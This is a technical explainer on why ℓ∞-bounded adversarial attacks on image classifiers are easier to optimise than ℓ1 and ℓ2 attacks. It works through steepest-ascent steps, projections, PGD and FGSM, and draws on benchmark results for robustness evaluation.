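# Why ℓ∞-bounded adversarial attacks are easier to optimise than ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, and what follows for attack design

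## What a norm-bounded attack is and what "easier to optimise" means

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns image classifiers. A neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds a pattern too faint for a person to notice, and the network gives the altered photograph a different label. An adversarial attack is the procedure that searches for such a pattern. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first noticing the effect in image classification, and name self-driving cars and malware detection among the places where it could do harm. Researchers also attack their own models to measure how easily they fail. This requires a good search, because a bad one finds few failures whether or not the model is sound.

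In an attack, an image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, called coordinates, with one for each colour channel of each pixel. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three channels, so d = 3,072. The attacker adds a perturbation δ, which is also a list of d numbers, and the model receives x + δ. Every coordinate of x + δ has to stay between 0 and 1 (the pixel range) for the result to be an image.

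Carlini and Wagner assume white-box access, meaning the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. They consider this realistic because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and use them against the original. White-box access lets the attacker compute gradients. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The loss, usually cross-entropy, is high when the correct class gets a low probability. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's parameters, while an attack uses the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input coordinate increases. Computing each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

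### Four ways to measure a perturbation

"Slightly" needs a number, and researchers usually take it from the family of ℓp norms:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Suppose that a perturbation raises one coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.3, lowers another by 0.4 and leaves the remaining 3,070 alone. Its ℓ1 size is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. Its ℓ2 size is the ordinary Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum, and in the limit nothing else counts: the ℓ∞ size is 0.4. The ℓ0 size is the number of changed coordinates, here 2. (Strictly, ℓ0 is not a norm, since doubling δ does not double it. Carlini and Wagner also count whole pixels rather than coordinates when they report it for colour images.)

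The attacker's budget ε is the maximum size of δ, and the perturbations within it form the ℓp ball of radius ε. An ℓ∞ budget caps each coordinate separately, so changing one coordinate doesn't reduce how much the others can change. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 budget is a total shared by all coordinates. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, point out that an ℓ1 budget limits the amount of change but doesn't specify how to distribute it. The attacker must also choose that distribution.

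The pixel range limits the change in each coordinate to at most 1, so a perturbation that changes k coordinates has ℓ1 norm at most k. The ℓ0 ball of a given radius therefore lies inside the ℓ1 ball of the same radius, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes. For example, a model that resisted every perturbation with ℓ1 norm up to 12 would also resist any change to 12 coordinates.

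### Two problems an attacker can pose

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, write down both of the problems that attacks try to solve. A fixed-budget attack takes ε as given and looks for the highest loss:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

where y is the correct label. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to the model giving x + δ a label other than y.

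In both problems, x + δ must also stay in the pixel range. Dong and colleagues add that exact solutions are usually infeasible to find, so every practical attack is an approximation.

Whether ℓ∞ is the easy norm depends on whether the attacker is solving the fixed-budget problem or the minimum-norm problem. In the fixed-budget problem the norm appears only as a limit, and the ℓ∞ limit is the simplest. In the minimum-norm problem the attacker minimises the norm itself. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of 102 attack implementations, that gradient descent cannot solve this problem directly because the condition that the label must change is not differentiable. A common workaround is to add the perturbation's size to the loss as a penalty. This works well with the squared ℓ2 norm, which is smooth, but poorly with the ℓ∞ norm, which depends only on the largest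 change. The gradient of the ℓ∞ norm therefore acts on one coordinate and ignores a second one that is almost as large.

A minimum-norm attack gives the success rate for every budget ε at once, by counting the images whose perturbation is smaller than ε. A fixed-budget attack can also be used to estimate the minimum norm, but it has to be run repeatedly. Cinà and colleagues start at some ε, halve it when the attack succeeds and double it when it fails, and then narrow the range by binary search, using ten runs in all.

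### Robust accuracy and the trouble with weak attacks

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that a model classifies correctly under attack, so inputs it misclassifies without an attack count as wrong. Success rates often exclude those inputs. For example, Dong and colleagues compute the success rate of an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, over only the correctly classified inputs. If a model classifies 90% of clean images correctly and an attack succeeds on 60% of those, the model's robust accuracy is 36%, not 40%.

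*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) defines the adversarial error rate by counting an input as an error if any allowed perturbation fools the model. In practice, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) notes, robust accuracy means accuracy under one fixed attack, typically projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a gradient step and moves the point back into the allowed set. Any adversarial example an attack finds is real, but it may miss others, so the measured accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and 50 of those 90 have allowed adversarial examples, its true robust accuracy is 40%. An attack that succeeds on only 30 of the 50 gives 60%, and the 20 it missed can't be detected from that figure alone.

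Errors of this sort have been large. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on every image they tried. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein (2021) used a new attack to show that earlier papers had also overestimated the ℓ1 robustness of their models, though the error was less extreme. Such errors sometimes occur because a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist, which is called gradient masking. Croce and Hein attribute much of the ℓ1 error to the design of the attacks.

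### Three senses of "easier"

A claim that one norm is easier to attack than another can mean that the attack needs fewer gradient evaluations, needs less tuning, or ends up closer to the best known attack. People tend to conflate these meanings, though the evidence for each is different.

Gradient evaluations are the simplest to count, and the extreme case is an attack that takes a single step. Cinà and colleagues ran one-step attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, one undefended and four defended, and gave each attack a score they call optimality. They plot robust accuracy against budget and compare the area under the curve with the area for a hypothetical best attack, which uses the smallest perturbation that any attack in the benchmark found for each image. An attack scores 100% if it matches this hypothetical attack on every image. The one-step attacks scored 62.9% in ℓ∞, 37.9% in ℓ2 and 28%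 in ℓ1. These figures come from the worst-performing library version of each attack, although the versions grouped together gave similar results.

According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), even a strong ℓ∞ PGD attack may need thousands of iterations to estimate robustness accurately. The loss can level off much sooner, as it did before the last step when Durgule ran 20-step ℓ∞ PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing pictures.

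Tuning covers everything the user has to choose: the step size, the number of steps, the number of random starts and the weight on a penalty. Croce and Hein say that choosing a step size for each defence is error-prone. According to *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size, was developed to remove this manual work. The user has more to get wrong in ℓ1, because PGD has a settled form in ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not in ℓ1. This is because, as Tramèr and Boneh explain, the steepest-ascent step in ℓ1 changes only one coordinate, which makes the attack very slow. For a practical attack, the user has to choose how many coordinates to change at each step.

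In *AttackBench*, the original code for the ℓ1 version of APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, while the version in ART, a popular library, scored about 26%. ART's ℓ∞ version also did worse than the original, but the score fell only from 97.5% to 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues attribute the ℓ1 drop to ART's default of five random starts instead of one, which uses up the allowed number of passes through the model. The two codebases may differ in other ways too, so this is only a hint that ℓ1 attacks are more sensitive to implementation differences.

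Ordinary PGD differs most clearly between norms in how close it comes to the best known attack. With about 1,000 steps, it reached 93.6% optimality in ℓ∞ and 55.6% in ℓ1. The ℓ∞ figure comes from a run on one image at a time and the ℓ1 figure from batches of 128, but this probably matters little, because the basic iterative method, a close relative of PGD without the random start, scored 95.1% one image at a time and 94.6% in batches. Most of the difference between norms disappears with specialised attacks, so the advantage of ℓ∞ is mainly that a simple method comes closer to the best known attack. The top scores on CIFAR-10 were 97.6% in ℓ∞, 93.2% in ℓ1 and 92.9% in ℓ2.

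The best known result can also change as people find better attacks. On CIFAR-10, Cinà and colleagues tested 33 implementations in ℓ∞ and 42 in ℓ2, but only 21 in ℓ1. If nobody has yet found a good attack in some norm, the mediocre ones will all look close to optimal.

### Easier to attack is not the same as more vulnerable

All three senses describe the search for an adversarial example. Vulnerability is a property of the model and the budget, namely how many images have an adversarial example inside the ball. Dong and colleagues illustrate the difference with two defences, one that falls to zero accuracy after 10 iterations of an attack and another that does so after 100. The second resists that attack better, but both have a worst-case accuracy of zero.

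Experiments by Shirian and colleagues show that, even within a single norm, a smaller set of perturbations can be easier to search. They took existing ℓ1 attacks and capped the change to any one coordinate, which can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the ℓ1 version of APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without the cap and on 67.25% with a cap of 4/255. Since the larger set contains every adversarial example in the smaller one, the uncapped search must have missed some.

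An attack's success rate at the usual budget depends on both the model's vulnerability and the quality of the search, and how much each contributes differs between norms. For CIFAR-10, Croce and Hein give 8/255 as the standard budget in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and use 12 in ℓ1. The ℓ1 budget is the least settled; Tramèr and Boneh trained with 2000/255, about 7.8, and Shirian and colleagues used 4. The table gives the sizes of three perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image in each norm.

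| Perturbation | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate up 0.3, another down 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Every coordinate moved by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| Twelve coordinates moved from 0 to 1 | 12 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| Usual budget | none | 12 | 0.5 | 0.031 |

The middle perturbation is a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every coordinate changes by the maximum amount allowed. Its ℓ2 norm is (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the ℓ2 budget, and its ℓ1 norm is about 96, eight times the ℓ1 budget. The twelve-coordinate perturbation just fits the ℓ1 budget but exceeds the ℓ∞ budget by a factor of about thirty-two. None of the three balls contains another. If an attack succeeds on 60% of images at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and on 40% at 12 in ℓ1, the difference may come from the budgets, the model or the search, and we can't determine which from the two percentages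 alone.

A fair test of difficulty compares each attack with the best result known for the same model in the same norm, as the optimality score does. Using the same ε in every norm does not make the attacks comparable. A perturbation's ℓ∞ size never exceeds its ℓ2 size, which never exceeds its ℓ1 size, so at equal ε the ℓ∞ ball contains the other two. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) gives this as the reason many studies choose ℓ∞. The mismatch grows with image size. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet models, a corner of the ℓ∞ ball at 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 12.

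### The short answer

When the perturbation budget is fixed, ℓ∞ attacks are easier to optimise because each coordinate has its own cap, so the sign of the gradient is enough to choose a step and plain PGD comes close to the best known attack. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack must also divide a shared budget among the coordinates, which weakens simple methods considerably in ℓ1 and less in ℓ2. When the attacker instead minimises the perturbation's size through a penalty, ℓ2 is easier to work with than ℓ∞. Neither result shows in which norm a model is more vulnerable.

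## How the norm shapes each step of the search

In each iteration of a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the attacker computes the gradient g, takes a step and projects the result back onto the allowed set. The gradient depends only on the model and the image. The norm affects the shape of the step and the projection, and ℓ∞ has the simplest rule for both.

### The best step for a linear loss

Close to the current point the loss is roughly linear, so a small step v changes it by

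g·v = g₁v₁ + g₂v₂ + … + g_d v_d.

The steepest-ascent step is the v of size at most ε that maximises this sum. (An attack with many steps uses the same formulas with a smaller number in place of ε.) The length of the step doesn't depend on the length of the gradient, which is useful because, according to *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, gradients at unperturbed images are typically too small for plain gradient steps to make efficient progress.

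In ℓ∞, each vᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise each product gᵢvᵢ on its own. Each product reaches its maximum, ε|gᵢ|, at vᵢ = ε·sign(gᵢ). The whole step is therefore ε·sign(g), and the predicted gain in loss is ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds g·v by ‖g‖₂‖v‖₂, and the two are equal only if v points in the direction of g. The step is therefore ε·g/‖g‖₂, with a gain of ε‖g‖₂.

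In ℓ1, the total change across all coordinates is at most ε, and each unit of change to coordinate i adds |gᵢ| to the loss. The loss therefore increases most, by ε‖g‖∞, when the step moves the coordinate with the largest |gᵢ| by ε and leaves the rest unchanged.

One formula covers all three cases. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, derive it for an attack that lowers the correct class's lead over the others, which only reverses the sign. Every p has a dual exponent q, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the best step is

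vᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1), with gain ε‖g‖_q.

For p = ∞, q is 1, so the exponent q − 1 is zero and the step depends only on the sign of each gradient coordinate. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the step is proportional to the gradient. As p falls towards 1, q grows without limit, and the high power makes every coordinate of the step negligible compared with the largest.

The same formula gives an estimate for minimum-norm attacks. Let m be the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let g be the gradient of m. Balda and colleagues show that if the linear approximation holds, no perturbation smaller than m/‖g‖_q can change the label. To first order, a model's ℓ∞ robustness therefore depends on the sum of the absolute values of g's entries, and its ℓ1 robustness depends on the largest of those values.

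### An example with four coordinates

If an image has four coordinates and the gradient is g = (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1), then g has an ℓ1 norm of 1.8, an ℓ2 norm of √1.16 ≈ 1.077 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.9.

| Norm | Budget | Steepest-ascent step | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 × 1.8 = 0.18 |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | (0.167, −0.093, 0.056, −0.019) | 0.2 × 1.077 ≈ 0.215 |
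| ℓ1 | 0.4 | (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

The ℓ1 step has twice the predicted gain of the ℓ∞ step because of the budgets. Moving all four coordinates by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 0.2 and an ℓ1 norm of 0.4. With these values as budgets, the ℓ∞ ball lies inside the ℓ2 ball, which lies inside the ℓ1 ball, so the maximum gain over the ℓ1 ball can't be smaller than the maximum over either of the others.

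At the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, none of the three balls contains another, and the ranking of their predicted gains depends on how evenly the gradient spreads over the image. If all 3,072 coordinates have a gradient of size c, the predicted gains are about 96c in ℓ∞, 28c in ℓ2 and 12c in ℓ1. If only one coordinate has a gradient of size c and the rest have none, they are about 0.03c, 0.5c and 12c. In this second case, at least eleven twelfths of the predicted ℓ1 gain is out of reach, because the pixel range limits the coordinate's change to at most 1.

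Even where the pixel range doesn't interfere, the ℓ1 step works poorly when repeated. Attackers repeat steps because the gradient changes along the way; if the loss were exactly linear, one step would give the best possible perturbation. Suppose that moving the first coordinate by 0.4 lowers its gradient from 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves the other gradients unchanged. The second coordinate now has the largest gradient, so the next step moves it by −0.4. The resulting perturbation, (0.4, −0.4, 0, 0), is twice the allowed size, and the projection cuts it to (0.2, −0.2, 0, 0). After two gradient computations, only two coordinates have changed, half of the first move has been undone, and the third coordinate, whose gradient is nearly as large, hasn't moved.

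Smaller steps avoid the overshoot but still change one coordinate at a time. An attack that starts from the clean image and takes 50 such steps changes at most 50 of the 3,072 coordinates in a CIFAR-10 image, while a single ℓ∞ step changes nearly all of them. Practical ℓ1 attacks such as SLIDE therefore change many coordinates in each step.

The one-coordinate step can also get stuck. If the coordinate with the largest gradient is already at 1 and its gradient still points upwards, the step pushes it out of the pixel range and the projection puts it back. This leaves the gradient unchanged, so the next step is the same. To avoid this, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* restricts the ℓ1 step to coordinates that can move in the gradient's direction without leaving the pixel range.

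### Separate and shared budgets

The ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 balls are all convex, so any point on the line between two allowed perturbations is also allowed. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, say that convexity helps attackers optimise in all three norms, and that the ℓ0 ball lacks it. Since the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls share this property, it can't explain why ℓ∞ attacks are easier to optimise than ℓ1 attacks.

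An ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, while an ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget is shared across coordinates. For a linear loss, the ℓ∞ problem therefore splits into d small problems, one per coordinate, and in each the attacker only has to choose whether to increase or decrease that coordinate. When the budget is shared, the attacker also needs to know how much each coordinate affects the loss relative to the others.

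This makes ℓ∞ steps tolerant of a common kind of error. Suppose the true gradient is still (0.9, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1), but the attacker uses an outdated estimate, (0.4, −0.5, 0.3, −0.1). The ℓ∞ step is unchanged because the signs are the same. The ℓ2 step moves the first coordinate too little, and its gain falls from 0.215 to 0.199, a loss of 8%. The ℓ1 step changes the second coordinate instead of the first and gains 0.20 instead of 0.36, a loss of 44%. These numbers are invented, but simple attacks rank in the same order in practice.

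Errors in sign have the opposite effect. If the attacker takes the last gradient to be +0.1 when it is −0.1, the ℓ∞ gain drops by 11%, the ℓ2 gain by less than 2% and the ℓ1 gain not at all. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025) note in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* that a little noise in near-zero gradients can turn the sign step far from the gradient's direction. But a wrong sign on coordinate i reduces the gain by only 2ε|gᵢ|, so the loss is smallest where noise is most likely to flip the sign.

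Giving each coordinate its own budget also helps when the loss is curved. If no coordinate's gradient changes sign anywhere in the ℓ∞ ball, moving any coordinate further in its own direction always raises the loss, regardless of the other coordinates. The corner that the first sign step reaches is then the exact maximum, even if the gradients grow or shrink tenfold along the way. This guarantee doesn't hold in ℓ2 or ℓ1, where the best way to divide the budget depends on the gradients' relative sizes, which can change during the search.

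The same contrast appears in the conditions that a finished attack has to meet. Mehouachi and Jabari assume that the loss curves upwards around the image, so that its maximum lies on the boundary of the ball, and describe the best perturbation for p ≥ 2 as one that the steepest-ascent formula reproduces. Leaving the pixel range aside, the conditions are as follows:

- In ℓ∞, every coordinate with a nonzero gradient is at its cap, on the side where the loss is higher.
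- In ℓ2, the change to each coordinate is proportional to its gradient at the perturbed point.
- In ℓ1, where the condition follows from the standard theory of constrained optimisation, all the changed coordinates have gradients of the same size, and no unchanged coordinate has a larger one.

The ℓ1 condition is met when shifting a little of the perturbation from one coordinate to another would not improve the attack. To meet it, the attack must find both which coordinates to change and by how much, whereas the ℓ∞ condition involves only signs.

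An experiment by Zhong and colleagues shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. It uses ℓ0, the extreme case, where the attacker may change a limited number of places by any amount. They trained a CIFAR-10 model on perturbations from a one-step sparse attack, then tested it on the same kind of perturbation scaled by factors between 0 and 1. Its accuracy never fell below 69.1%. Sparse-AutoAttack, a combination of much stronger attacks, reduced it to zero while changing the same number of places. Because no rescaling worked and the two attacks changed very different places, Zhong and colleagues conclude that the one-step attack had picked the wrong ones. Some resistance was to be expected, since the model had trained on such perturbations, and an ℓ1 attacker has more freedom than an ℓ0 attacker. Still, shared budgets make this kind of failure possible, and it can't occur in ℓ∞.

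### Moving back into the allowed set

After a step, the attacker projects the perturbation to the nearest allowed one. "Nearest" means nearest in Euclidean distance, whichever norm defines the budget.

The ℓ∞ projection clips each coordinate to the range [−ε, ε]. The ℓ2 projection rescales a perturbation that is too long by multiplying it by ε/‖δ‖₂. The ℓ1 projection uses soft-thresholding, which subtracts the same amount η from the absolute value of every coordinate and sets to zero any that would become negative. The attacker has to choose η so that the remaining absolute values add up to exactly ε.

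To find η, the attacker sorts the absolute changes from largest to smallest, γ₁ ≥ γ₂ ≥ …, and considers keeping only the first j. Subtracting (γ₁ + … + γⱼ − ε)/j from each of these would reduce their sum to ε. The attacker sets η to this amount for the largest j at which γⱼ exceeds it. Sorting takes O(d log d) time, which is small compared with a pass through the network.

Applied to the perturbation (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, −0.05), with the budgets of the earlier example, the projections give:

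| Norm | Budget | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.1 | Clip at ±0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.05) |
| ℓ2 | 0.2 | Multiply by 0.53 | (0.159, −0.106, 0.053, −0.026) |
| ℓ1 | 0.4 | Subtract 0.067 from each size | (0.233, −0.133, 0.033, 0) |

The three projections differ most clearly on the last coordinate. The ℓ∞ clip leaves it unchanged because it is within the per-coordinate limit. The ℓ2 rescaling halves it because the perturbation as a whole is too long. The ℓ1 soft-thresholding sets it to zero. Soft-thresholding removes the smallest changes first, so a step that adds a little to each of many coordinates may lose most of its effect in the ℓ1 projection.

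The altered image must also stay in the pixel range, which takes no extra work in ℓ∞. The cap keeps coordinate i between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε, and the pixel range keeps it between 0 and 1, so together they restrict it to a single interval. The intersection of the ℓ∞ ball and the pixel range is therefore a box, and one clip projects onto it exactly.

Clipping after rescaling generally misses the nearest allowed point in ℓ2, because an ℓ2 ball is not a box. Suppose the first coordinate of the image is 0.9, so it can rise by only 0.1, and the others have plenty of room. Clipping the ℓ2 result in the table gives (0.1, −0.106, 0.053, −0.026), which is allowed but has length 0.157, leaving about a fifth of the budget unused. The nearest allowed perturbation is (0.1, −0.151, 0.076, −0.038), which uses the full budget by changing the other coordinates more. In ℓ1, the same clipping leaves a third of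 the budget unused. Croce and Hein, who derived an efficient exact projection for ℓ1, expect the pixel range to matter most in that norm because its budget is much larger.

In an ℓ∞ attack, each coordinate has its own perturbation limit. When a coordinate reaches the edge of the pixel range before reaching that limit, the unused part can't be transferred to other coordinates.

### Does an ℓ∞ attack stay where the loss is linear?

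Another explanation sometimes given for why ℓ∞ attacks are easier to optimise is that they change each coordinate only slightly. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, no coordinate moves by more than about 0.031. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows one coordinate to move by 0.5, and an ℓ1 budget of 12 allows twelve coordinates to move by 1, their whole range. The gradient at the original image should still be roughly right after a change of 0.031, but may be useless after a change of 1.

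The trouble is that an ℓ∞ step moves nearly all the coordinates at once. To second order, the error of the linear approximation is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This error is at most half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared Euclidean length of δ. A full ℓ∞ perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image has a squared length of 3.02, and a full ℓ2 perturbation has only 0.25. The bound on the error is therefore twelve times looser in ℓ∞, and by this measure the loss should look most linear to an ℓ2 attacker. A full ℓ1 perturbation can be on either side, with a squared length between 0.05, when it spreads evenly over the image, and 12, when it moves twelve coordinates across their range. (Zhong and colleagues list 24 as the common ℓ1 budget, which would double the upper figure.)

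Both arguments are heuristic. Small changes to each coordinate don't guarantee a small error, because the coordinates don't affect the loss separately. The bound based on length is for the worst direction, which an attack may not follow. Measuring the error for full perturbations in each norm, on the same models, would give better evidence than either argument.

The closest measurements compare training methods. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) measured how far a network's last hidden layer departs from its linear approximation as the input moves away from CIFAR-10 images in random and adversarial directions. Adversarially trained networks were much closer to linear than ordinary ones, and stayed so over roughly the distance used in their training. The networks are piecewise linear, and adversarial training enlarged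 the linear pieces around the data. The paper plots this departure against ℓ2 distance only, so the results don't rank the norms, but they do mean that how far an attacker can trust a gradient depends heavily on the model.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the adversarial loss is more "craggy" in ℓ0 than in ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. But they examine how the loss changes with the model's parameters, which matters for training a model and not for finding an adversarial example near an image.

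An ℓ∞ budget doesn't guarantee that the loss is linear throughout the ball. Catastrophic overfitting, a failure in adversarial training, is indirect evidence of this. Some researchers save time by training on examples from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single full-size ℓ∞ step. Sometimes the model's accuracy against attacks with many steps suddenly collapses while it continues to resist FGSM. This couldn't happen if the loss were linear throughout the ball, because the FGSM step would already be the best perturbation.

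*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) links the collapse to the error of the linear approximation within the budget, and penalises that error during training to prevent the collapse. Sivashankar's experiments on a simple network, in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021), suggest that keeping the loss close to linear may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

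Mehouachi and Jabari report that one-step training on CIFAR-10 collapsed in ℓ∞ with a budget of 8/255 and stayed stable in ℓ2 with a budget of 32/255. This comparison changes the length of the perturbation along with the norm, so it is only weak evidence against the idea that ℓ∞ steps stay in the linear region. The ℓ2 perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.125 and the ℓ∞ perturbation about 1.74, nearly fourteen times as much.

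The experiments with norms between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ also let the maximum perturbation length grow with p, because they kept the budget ε at 8/255 throughout. The largest ℓ2 length this budget allows is ε·d^(1/2 − 1/p), which on CIFAR-10 is 0.23 at p = 4, 1.05 at p = 16 and 1.35 at p = 32. Training was stable at low p and began to collapse somewhere around p = 16 to 32, which the increase in length alone could explain.

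Mehouachi and Jabari prefer an explanation based on concentrated gradients. The cosine of the angle between the gradient and its sign vector is ‖g‖₁/(‖g‖₂√d), which is 1 when all the gradient's coordinates have equal magnitude and falls as a few come to dominate. For the four-coordinate example, the angle is about 33 degrees. In their experiments the angle widened as the collapse began, but this could as easily be an effect of the collapse as a cause. All of this evidence also concerns models that adapt to the attack during training, whereas robustness evaluations attack a fixed model.

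The small change per coordinate probably helps ℓ∞ attacks, but it is a weaker explanation than each coordinate having its own budget. Separate budgets favour ℓ∞ over ℓ2 even when the ℓ∞ perturbation is longer. In that case linearity would favour ℓ2, if judged by the perturbation's length.

Giving each coordinate a separate budget doesn't make ℓ∞ attacks easy for every objective. Roth and colleagues list known results for an exactly linear network, where the attacker wants to change the logits as much as possible. If the attacker measures that change by its Euclidean length, finding the best ℓ∞ perturbation is NP-hard, so no method is known or expected to solve every case efficiently. The best ℓ1 perturbation is simple to find. The length is a convex function of the perturbation, so it reaches its maximum over either ball at a corner. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker can try all 6,144 corners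 of the ℓ1 ball, two for each coordinate, but not all 2³⁰⁷² corners of the ℓ∞ ball.

Neither half of this result applies to ordinary attacks. To cause a misclassification, an attacker can raise the logit of one wrong class relative to that of the correct class. On a linear network, the difference between the two logits is linear in the input, so the sign step solves the ℓ∞ problem exactly for each wrong class, and with ten classes there are only nine to try. In ℓ1, the shortcut fails because a corner of the ball at a budget of 12 moves one coordinate by 12, which is more than the pixel range allows. The attacker could instead move twelve coordinates across their full range, but there are more than 10³³ ways to choose them.

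## Running a sign-gradient attack under an ℓ∞ budget

The simplest ℓ∞ attack computes one gradient, keeps only its signs and moves every coordinate by the full budget. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues offered FGSM's success as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly. On a linear model, the effect of the step grows with the number of inputs, so changes too small to see in any one pixel add up in a large image. Logistic regression, a linear model, misclassified 1.6% of handwritten 3s and 7s from the MNIST dataset, and FGSM raised the error to 99% at ε = 0.25. At the same budget, an undefended neural network trained on all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images.

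FGSM is a poor test of a model trained on FGSM examples. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) describes one that correctly classified 76.6% of clean images but 86% to 89% of attacked ones. The perturbation depends on the correct label in such a simple way that the model can learn to recognise it. The paper advises against using FGSM to evaluate robustness.

### Repeating the step

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the basic iterative method, which replaces the single large step with many small ones and clips the image back into the allowed box after each. On the 0–255 pixel scale, they used a step size of 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives ten steps for a budget of 8. This lets the attack reach the edge of the box while keeping the computation manageable.

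On 50,000 ImageNet photographs, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at the smallest budget, 2, but accuracy then stayed roughly level until the budget reached 32. The best possible attack can only improve as the budget grows, so FGSM's single step was failing to use the extra budget. The basic iterative method did better than FGSM at budgets below 48.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used the same update but started from a random point in the ball. This is the attack that most people now mean by ℓ∞ PGD:

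xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where Π is the clip back into the allowed box. The attacker chooses the step size α, the number of steps, the number of random starts and the loss L.

Mądry and colleagues say they took sign steps because this makes the step size simpler to choose. Each coordinate moves by exactly α whatever the gradient's size, so the attacker can set α as a fraction of ε without knowing the scale of the model's gradients.

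With ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, an attack that starts from the clean image reaches a corner of the ball in four steps if no gradient coordinate changes sign. With a random start, a coordinate can begin at the bound opposite the one it is moving towards, and then it needs eight steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps during training, so about one coordinate in eight starts too far from its bound to reach it, ignoring the limits on pixel values. The number of steps times α must be at least 2ε to ensure that every coordinate can reach its bound. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 40 steps of 2ε/40, which meets this condition exactly.

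The later steps correct the signs. As the image moves, some gradients change sign, and those coordinates leave their caps and move towards the opposite ones at 2/255 per step. Mądry and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, seven PGD steps to 50.0% and twenty steps to 45.8%. A single gradient therefore produced three quarters of the drop produced by twenty steps. They report that other settings made no significant further difference.

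On their MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, restarts lowered accuracy more than extra steps did, but took more computation. Accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, and 90.4% after 20 runs of 40 steps. With restarts, an image counts as correctly classified only if every run fails to change its label. *ME-Net* (2019) includes similar tests of the CIFAR-10 network, using 100 steps of size 4/255. Accuracy fell from 43.8% to 41.9% as the number of restarts rose, and smaller steps made the attack stronger.

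### What many random starts found

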